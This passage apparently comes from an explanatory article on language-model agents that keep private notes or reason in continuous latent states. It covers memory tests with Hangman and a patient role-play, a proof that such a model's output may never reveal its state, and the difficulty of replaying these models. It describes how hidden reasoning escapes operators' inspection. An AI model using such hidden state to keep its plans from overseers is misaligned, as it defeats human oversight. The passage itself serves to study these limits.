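The last column is for a system in which the model rewrites a block of notes, usually fewer than 100 tokens, at each turn. Four existing memory systems, which mainly store and retrieve parts of the visible conversation, passed at most 14 per cent of the games. In a second task, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, the notes raised the pass rate from 2 to 70 per cent for the smallest model, but only from 12 to 18 per cent for Qwen3 32B.

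An agent with private notes has a hidden state again, so the visible text no longer determines what it will do next. In Hangman, the user can work out the secret word by choosing letters that split the remaining candidates, because the rules specify how each answer depends on the word. No such rules connect an agent's private plan to its answers. The user can ask about the plan, as in the test, but has to trust the answer.

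### Reasoning without words

Hidden reasoning and private notes are still text, which the operator can read. A model that reasons in continuous latent states feeds its activations back as its next input without turning them into tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a model feeds its activations back through a linear map, its output may never reveal its state, or even the state's "meaning", the class of texts that the model treats as equivalent. They construct a network whose state stays in a region where the visible output is always the same. They chose this extreme example to show that such models can exist, and it is little evidence of what training would produce.

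Someone with the weights, the complete input and any hidden prompt could still run a copy of a language model that feeds its activations straight back into itself, but rounding errors would matter more than in an ordinary model. In an ordinary model, the recorded tokens bring the copy back to the right text at every step. Without this correction, rounding errors could grow as they do in a recurrent network that magnifies small differences. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares the processing in language models to the stretching and folding that makes chaotic systems sensitive to such differences.
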